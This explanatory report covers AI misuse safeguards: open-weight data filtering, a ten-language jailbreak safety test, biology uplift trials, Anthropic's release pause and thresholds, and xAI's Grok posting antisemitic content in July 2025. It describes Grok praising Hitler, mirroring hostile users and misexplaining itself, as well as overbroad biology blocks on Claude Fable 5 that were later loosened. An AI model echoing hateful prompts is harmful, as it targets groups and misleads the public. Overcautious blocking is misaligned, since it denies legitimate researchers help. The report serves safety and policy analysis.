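A more promising safeguard for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Refusals would then matter less, because there would be less to extract. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report mentions early evidence that this can work while preserving harmless abilities. In October 2026 the Institute tested it on open-weight protein models, which work with biological data instead of ordinary text. It found the filtering effective and selective, but someone with the right data might be able to undo it by training the model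 further. The result may not carry over to language models, whose training text covers many subjects and could contain the same information in less obvious places.

Safeguards on the leading closed models can give defenders time, even if open-weight models stay unprotected. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so an ability that only a few companies' models have today will later be available to many more people. The Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or expect a dangerous capability and when malicious users can make practical use of it. During that time, governments can prepare and software makers can fix flaws.

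The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If nobody can add lasting protection to open-weight models, even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay access to a given level of hacking help by only about 4 to 7 months. The gap may be different for biology.

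### The joint test in ten languages

Most safety training and testing has been in English, which could leave users of other languages with weaker protection. An international network of government AI institutes tested this with two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

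They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They used machine and human translation to produce more than 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. For some languages, they translated only part of the set. A third language model judged every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements. Where the model and the human disagreed, the human judgement counted.

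On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, against 73.7 percent of the other's. The paper doesn't reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable.

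Some of the remaining answers were harmless. An answer had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, so weak language skills can lower a model's score without making it more dangerous. The models sometimes wrote gibberish or drifted into another language. In one Telugu test, a model answered a question about a person's parents with incoherent text about a film star, which would not help anyone invade the person's privacy.

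The models were sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. On privacy, one model's results were about 8 percent worse in English than in the best-performing language, and the second model's were about 14 percent worse. English answers sometimes opened with a warning and then gave information that could help a user violate someone's privacy.

The same pattern misled the judging model. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model's answer explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judging model accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test. Human and machine judgements differed by more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages, and by 18.9 percent in Japanese. A fully automated test could therefore have given Japanese a noticeably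 wrong score.

Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team found that one prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Testers who translate prompts without checking local law may penalise a model for helping with something legal. Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run in each language, with few reviewers for most languages, and they treat the findings as indicative.

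The models were old by the time the paper appeared in January 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and found three joint tests by the network, the last from July 2025. A small later experiment suggests that the language gap persisted. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, another open-weight model, on 75 harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3 percent) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

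Zero unsafe answers out of 75 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was perfectly safe in English. The experiment also used machine translation and an automated judge, both of which had caused problems in the network's test. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so the leading commercial models may have a smaller gap or none.

### Anthropic's release pause

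Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he writes that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get harmful help. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that these filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

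The release pause is separate from the company's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced both in the same essay, and some headlines confused them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment. In the passage announcing the release pause, Amodei sets no end date because the pause depends on the filters. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

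The pause fits the Institute's finding that better models don't automatically come with better safeguards. It also shows a company can hold back a release when its filters fall behind, at some commercial cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards and other safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. If the Institute is right that robustness depends mostly on effort, the extra staff should help.

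But the pause covers only new general releases, so it doesn't address weaknesses in models that people can already use, and other companies can continue to release their own models. Anthropic also sets the standard and judges when its filters have met it. It could let outsiders check the improvement by publishing how long independent experts took to break the old and new filters, and what share of harmless requests each one blocked.

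## Whether harmful answers help people cause harm: trials with novices

Even an accurate answer from a jailbroken model may be useless to a novice, or no more useful than what a search engine finds. In 2023, Ji and colleagues called for research comparing models with Google, and several groups have since run trials.

### Uplift and the comparison group

A model's uplift is how much better people do with it than with their usual tools. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices write a workable plan with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has added very little if 28 out of 100 similar novices manage it with a search engine, but a great deal if only 5 do. Without a comparison group, researchers would see only the 30 and couldn't tell which was the case.

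Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, and even a study of weapons planning may break national security law or an international treaty. Researchers therefore often test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Experts disagree about how far the results can be extrapolated to real attacks.

### Writing a plan: the Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute grades plans written by AI on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has had some of those plans carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

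Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so having 4.7 times the odds is different from being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 1.175/2.175, or about 54 percent. The two ends of the confidence interval would give rates of about 41 and 66 percent.

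The same odds ratio can describe very different effects, as these invented baselines show.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Times as likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9 percent | 4.4 |
| 20 percent | 54 percent | 2.7 |
| 60 percent | 88 percent | 1.5 |

In the first row, most people still fail with a model, and in the last, most succeed without one. A policymaker would probably worry most about the middle row, where few novices can do the task without a model but about half can with one.

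### Doing the work: a trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

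The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

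Other results were more favourable to the models. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. On one core task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group had completed the step. They estimated from all five tasks combined that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

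The models made mistakes that were hard for novices to notice. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants who used them requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a manual technique that is hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that models would have helped.

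### Why the two results can both be true

The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. Someone with a feasible plan can still contaminate a sample or misjudge when to move to the next stage. Hong and colleagues' participants had to get every core task right, so doing better on one task could easily leave the final completion rate unchanged.

The laboratory trial was also too small, given how few people finished. The researchers had assumed beforehand that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

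But low statistical power doesn't account for the whole difference. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory work by 4.7, about 25 percent of the model group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. That is nearly four times the internet group's rate, while the trial's confidence interval extends only to 2.62 times. Multiplying the odds by 2.8, the lowest value in the Institute's interval, would just fit. The trial is therefore compatible with a moderate effect on laboratory work, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Institute's main estimate for planning. Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

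The age of the models probably explains less, because the Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025 and Hong and colleagues' participants used models from the middle of that year. Newer models have since replaced both sets, which is the larger problem.

A third study supports the distinction between planning and doing. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than with novices, so the novices were not making full use of them.

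According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy in that study was about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them. The novices improved a great deal but still got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of the two accuracies is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9, which is closer to the published 4.16, so that figure may also be an odds ratio.

It is still unclear whether practice with models would close the gap between planning and doing. In its internal studies, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the only task where enough people succeeded to test for one. Where the link exists, it may be because more determined participants both used the model more and worked harder.

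### Tests of newer models

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much larger planning study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In it, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, and another used a model that had not yet been released. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with.

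The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only radiological plans met this standard, although experts judged the instruction in 19 percent of the model-assisted biological plans to be at expert level.

This standard is strict, so a model could make a difference and still be found to give "no material uplift", for example by helping people start a plan but not improve one. The study is also limited in the same way as the Institute's, because nobody carried out the plans. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

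These results are more worrying than those of an early trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues also describe. That trial compared teams with and without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the quality of their attack plans.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. In a 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared biologists with doctorates who used the model to similarly qualified biologists who had only the internet. The model group averaged 0.64 out of 1 and the internet group 0.37, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable. Someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues' participants often could not do. A trial that finds little uplift for novices is therefore weak evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist with bad intentions.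 There are far fewer such biologists than novices, but they start much closer to being able to cause harm.

### Anthropic's capability thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before trials like these can settle how much it helps people cause harm. Anthropic bases this decision partly on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

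Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The thresholds therefore affect who can use a model and with which filters, but a model that reaches one can still be released.

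Anthropic treats its models as able to help a novice make a known weapon, although Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on much simpler work. The models are more than a year apart, which explains some of the difference. Anthropic was also careful to say only that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. A company can treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out, which requires less evidence than finding that the model is dangerous.

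It is becoming harder to judge whether models cross the higher threshold, CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's report on the generation that includes Mythos 5, says that Mythos 5 does not cross it but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgments from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

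Outside reviewers have questioned how much the tests behind these judgments can detect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful strategic and technical help from the model. Such exercises are slow to repeat for every release. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

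### Fraud and cyberattacks

Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, so the evidence on these harms includes real cases. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report describes scammers who cloned a voice to impersonate a relative, and executives who transferred millions to fraudsters. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues also find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed hackers use AI in their operations. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

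These cases prove that people misuse chatbots, but not that chatbots make them better able to cause harm. A gang that sends phishing emails written by a chatbot may have sent similar ones before, and researchers have no similar gang without a chatbot for comparison. A rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. Bengio and colleagues are therefore uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, although they think it has contributed to their speed and reach.

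Data on the extent of AI-enabled fraud and other criminal content are limited. Banks and individual victims may keep quiet out of embarrassment, and a victim often can't tell whether a message came from a model. Surveys can help with some crimes. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent, but that figure doesn't measure how many scams involve a language model.

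Fraud would be easier to study in a trial than weapons work. Researchers could ask people to write simulated phishing emails for a company that had agreed to take part, give half of the writers access to a model, and count how many employees clicked the links. Even if the model raised the click rate, it might not increase real fraud, because fraudsters may be short of something other than good emails, such as bank accounts that can receive stolen money.

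### Acting before harm is shown

The case for acting early is strongest for biology, because a successful attack could kill a great many people, and waiting for one as proof of the danger would defeat the purpose of safeguards. Trials also take too long to guide each release. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models before its eight weeks of laboratory work ended. In 2025 both companies and Google DeepMind added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of this.

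Early action also has drawbacks, mainly for people with legitimate questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted even basic biology questions to an older model. That month an anonymous biologist objected, in an essay summarised in *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), that every technology has good and bad uses. The biologist argued that Anthropic should have to show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad for AI in biology before restricting access.

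*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to cut down on false alarms. It kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons, so they still hinder researchers in those fields. But the change suggests that the original blocks were much broader than the danger required, and that a company can correct such a mistake within two months. By contrast, a company could not take back an open-weight model that turned out to be dangerous.

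Both sides should say what evidence would change their minds. People who argue that the risk cannot be ruled out are setting a standard no trial can meet, because even a large trial leaves some range of possible effects. Hong and colleagues could not exclude an effect of up to 2.6 times on a typical task, and a trial ten times the size would still not exclude a smaller one. Critics who ask for proof of harm should say whether a trial of stand-in tasks would count, because the alternative is to wait for an attack. Gupta and colleagues offer a partial answer by setting in advance how much improvement would count as material. Their cut-off of a tenth of the scale is a judgment, and a government might reasonably choose a lower cut-off for biological weapons than for less destructive ones.

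The argument for waiting is weaker for fraud, where misuse is already documented. Starting with light safeguards is also less risky there, because most individual losses are limited and companies can learn from each case. But companies lack a way to tell whether a safeguard has reduced fraud or fraudsters have just switched to another model.

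## A failure that fits several categories: Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

The antisemitic posts that the chatbot Grok published in July 2025 are harder to sort than an invented court citation, which is plainly a falsehood, or weapons advice obtained with a jailbreak, which is plainly elicited harm. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence), and answers users in public on X, Musk's social network. In less than a day, Grok made false claims, expressed hatred of Jews and followed the lead of users who wanted it to do both.

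### The new instructions and the posts

X users ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post. Musk had complained for weeks that its answers were "parroting legacy media", according to Czopek's (2025) *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In June he asked users for politically incorrect but true statements that xAI would use to train Grok. Users' replies included many falsehoods, such as a claim that second-hand smoke doesn't exist.

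On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, according to the news agency JNS, the company told Grok in its system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder reports that the instruction applied only to well-substantiated claims. In another new line, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

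The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had mocked children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok treated the account as genuine and linked its surname to a supposed pattern among left-wing activists. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

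Grok also insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and Turkish authorities objected to what it wrote about President Erdoğan, as Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) describes. Grok wrote violent sexual fantasies about a member of the public as well.

Most of the public evidence consists of screenshots that people shared because the posts were shocking. Mowshowitz points out in *No, Grok, No* that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the user asked for. The screenshots and xAI's apology establish that the posts were real, but not what share of Grok's replies that day were hateful.

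### xAI's explanation

That evening xAI said it was deleting the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It also removed the "politically incorrect" line, and for a time Grok replied only with images. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

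Late on 11 July the company apologised and gave a more specific cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said it had updated code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, accidentally adding old instructions to those Grok received. The old instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot on X. Staff had noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so by the company's own timeline they took at least three hours to switch it off.

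To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove part of a system and see whether its behaviour changes. They blamed three of the old lines:

- one told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending politically correct people
- one told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- one told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging

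According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values". They also made it repeat whatever views it found earlier in a thread, including hate speech.

Ablation is a sensible way to test a prompt because everything else can stay the same. But xAI's statement includes no figures for how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each line, so outsiders have to trust the conclusion.

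The explanation may also be incomplete. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* dates the first antisemitic material to the weekend of 5 and 6 July, before the faulty update. If so, the old instructions can't have caused all of it. Mowshowitz, writing before the apology, doubted that the public "politically incorrect" line could have caused all of it either. He was confident that it would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he suspected that xAI had also trained the model further.

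Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes another theory, that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before announcing it on 9 July. The main clue is that Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Neither theory is proven. The difference matters because deleting three lines from a prompt would not undo something the model had learned in training.

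Grok's own posts don't help settle this. One gave "an earlier model iteration" as the cause, which doesn't match xAI's later account. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is no better evidence than ChatGPT's assurance in the Mata case that an invented decision was real.

### How governments responded

A Turkish court acted first, blocking access on 9 July to some of Grok's posts for insulting the president, the republic's founder and religious values. A legal scholar put the number of blocked posts at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The court's grounds had little to do with the antisemitic posts, and an insult can break Turkish law without being false or biased against a group.

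The same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said, according to Polskie Radio. Bloomberg Law's *Europe's Clash With Musk's xAI Escalates on Grok's Rants* (2025) reports that a German lawmaker called for sanctions over the antisemitic posts. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), replied to Poland that the law obliges X to assess and reduce the risks Grok poses. X has this duty whether or not a user provoked the post.

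### Falsehood, bias or elicited harm

The posts can be called a falsehood because Grok mistook the troll account's invented persona for a real person and used her to support a false generalisation about Jews. A tester quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and search results. On this reading, whoever ran the account is responsible, as is xAI for making Grok more likely to accept false claims, and the remedy is fact-checking, either through better sources or a second system that checks claims before Grok posts them.

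Fact-checking would have removed the pretext for some of the posts, but not the hatred. Praise for Hitler is a judgement, and it would have been just as vile if the woman had existed. Fact-checking is better suited to a later mistake. After Grok 4's release, users who asked for its surname sometimes got the reply "MechaHitler". xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model has no surname, so it had searched the web and found the meme about itself.

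Bias describes the content of the antisemitic posts more fully. Grok treated Jewish surnames as evidence of bad intent and responded to a photograph of eight Jewish men with stereotypes. Ji and colleagues would classify these posts as biased and toxic text, while NIST has a separate category for hateful content. If bias is the right category, then xAI is responsible because it chose the training and the instructions, and it should change one or the other.

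Reports at the time indicated that only the public chatbot on X was affected and that the private version of Grok behaved normally. If both used the same model, the difference came from the instructions or the surrounding posts. The New York Times also tested how far Grok's political answers shifted as xAI rewrote its prompt. According to The Decoder, by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but still leaned left on topics such as abortion. A few words in a prompt can therefore change many answers, though some of what the model learned in training persists.

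The usual tests of political slant could easily have missed the problem, because they compare answers to opposed requests, so a model that abused both sides equally would pass. Bias also does not explain the insults to Polish politicians very well, because they targeted individuals.

Musk's comment that Grok was "too compliant" points to elicited harm. Users did ask leading questions, and some enjoyed the results. This reading moves part of the blame from the company to its users. Under it, the remedy is to train the model to refuse more firmly, or to add a filter like the one xAI announced on the first evening. A filter has the advantage that it can block a hateful post before anyone knows what caused it.

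But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Users who did prompt them hardly needed a jailbreak. Government testers spend hours looking for ways around the best safeguards, while one of these users only asked which historical figure would be best at dealing with a problem. xAI said its instructions had led Grok to match the tone of hostile posts instead of refusing. A filter may also miss milder material, such as a reply that attributes a conspiracy theory about Jewish film executives to unnamed "critics".

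All three readings are partly right because the same few lines of instructions can produce all three failures. Suppose a user posts a hateful claim and tags Grok. An instruction to reflect the post's tone makes Grok more likely to agree than refuse, and an instruction not to fear giving offence removes a reason for restraint. The model then writes whatever false details suit a confident, hostile reply. A small change by the developer was enough to cause this, without an attack on the system.

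The three categories are therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for finding the cause. If xAI had treated the posts only as misuse, it might have strengthened refusals and left the old instructions in place. Deleting the instructions addresses all three failures, if xAI identified the right instructions.

### Poor testing or a general lack of control

Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) argues that Grok's failures are a symptom of a general problem. Grok praised Hitler although no programmer wrote code telling it to, because models learn their behaviour from examples. Developers also can't inspect models part by part, as an engineer inspects a car. AI companies have strong reasons to avoid such scandals, yet the scandals continue. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single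 sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

xAI had an unusually bad year. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without Musk's authorization. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. The company attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to stop employees from changing it without review. The old instructions reached the public less than two months later.

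Mowshowitz makes the obvious point that a company should test such changes before releasing them. Replaying a few hundred recent threads with the new instructions would probably have exposed the problem, since users ran into it within hours. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that xAI deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value".

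I think poor testing is the better explanation of this incident, but it doesn't refute the broader worry. Testing was necessary because nobody could tell from the wording of three ordinary-looking instructions what the model would do with them. If developers understood their models better, they could predict such effects instead of having to test for them, and testing finds only the problems that come up in the test. We can't tell from this incident how often careful developers are surprised in the same way, because a bad prompt that a company catches before release seldom makes the news.

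Researchers could narrow the disagreement by adding xAI's three lines to the prompts of several companies' models, showing the models the same hostile threads and comparing the replies. If only Grok praised Hitler, that would point to something particular in its training. If most of the models did, other companies would be relying on prompts that a careless edit could spoil.

### What xAI and regulators have done since

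xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them and published the new prompt. It had already begun publishing prompts after the May incident, so that the public could review every change, as VentureBeat reports. That evidently did not prevent the July failure, because the old lines came in through separate code. A government agency that asks a vendor for its system prompt should therefore ask for the complete text that the model receives.

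The revised instructions were hardly a retreat from the earlier ones. The Decoder reports that they told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X. Within days, Grok 4's prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. An episode in August 2026 was much closer to plain elicited harm. Users exploited a loophole involving their X profiles to make Grok post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

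On 19 September 2025 the European Commission sent X questions about Grok, including some on the antisemitic posts. It fined X €120 million that December, but according to PPC Land the fine was for a deceptive verification badge, a poor advertising archive and blocking researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), covers illegal content in general but names only sexual images as an example. The investigation was still open in December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

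Other authorities have also focused on images or on the platform. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026 over sexualised pictures made without consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, warned X in October about how well it removes illegal hate and terrorist content. That is a separate matter from what Grok writes.
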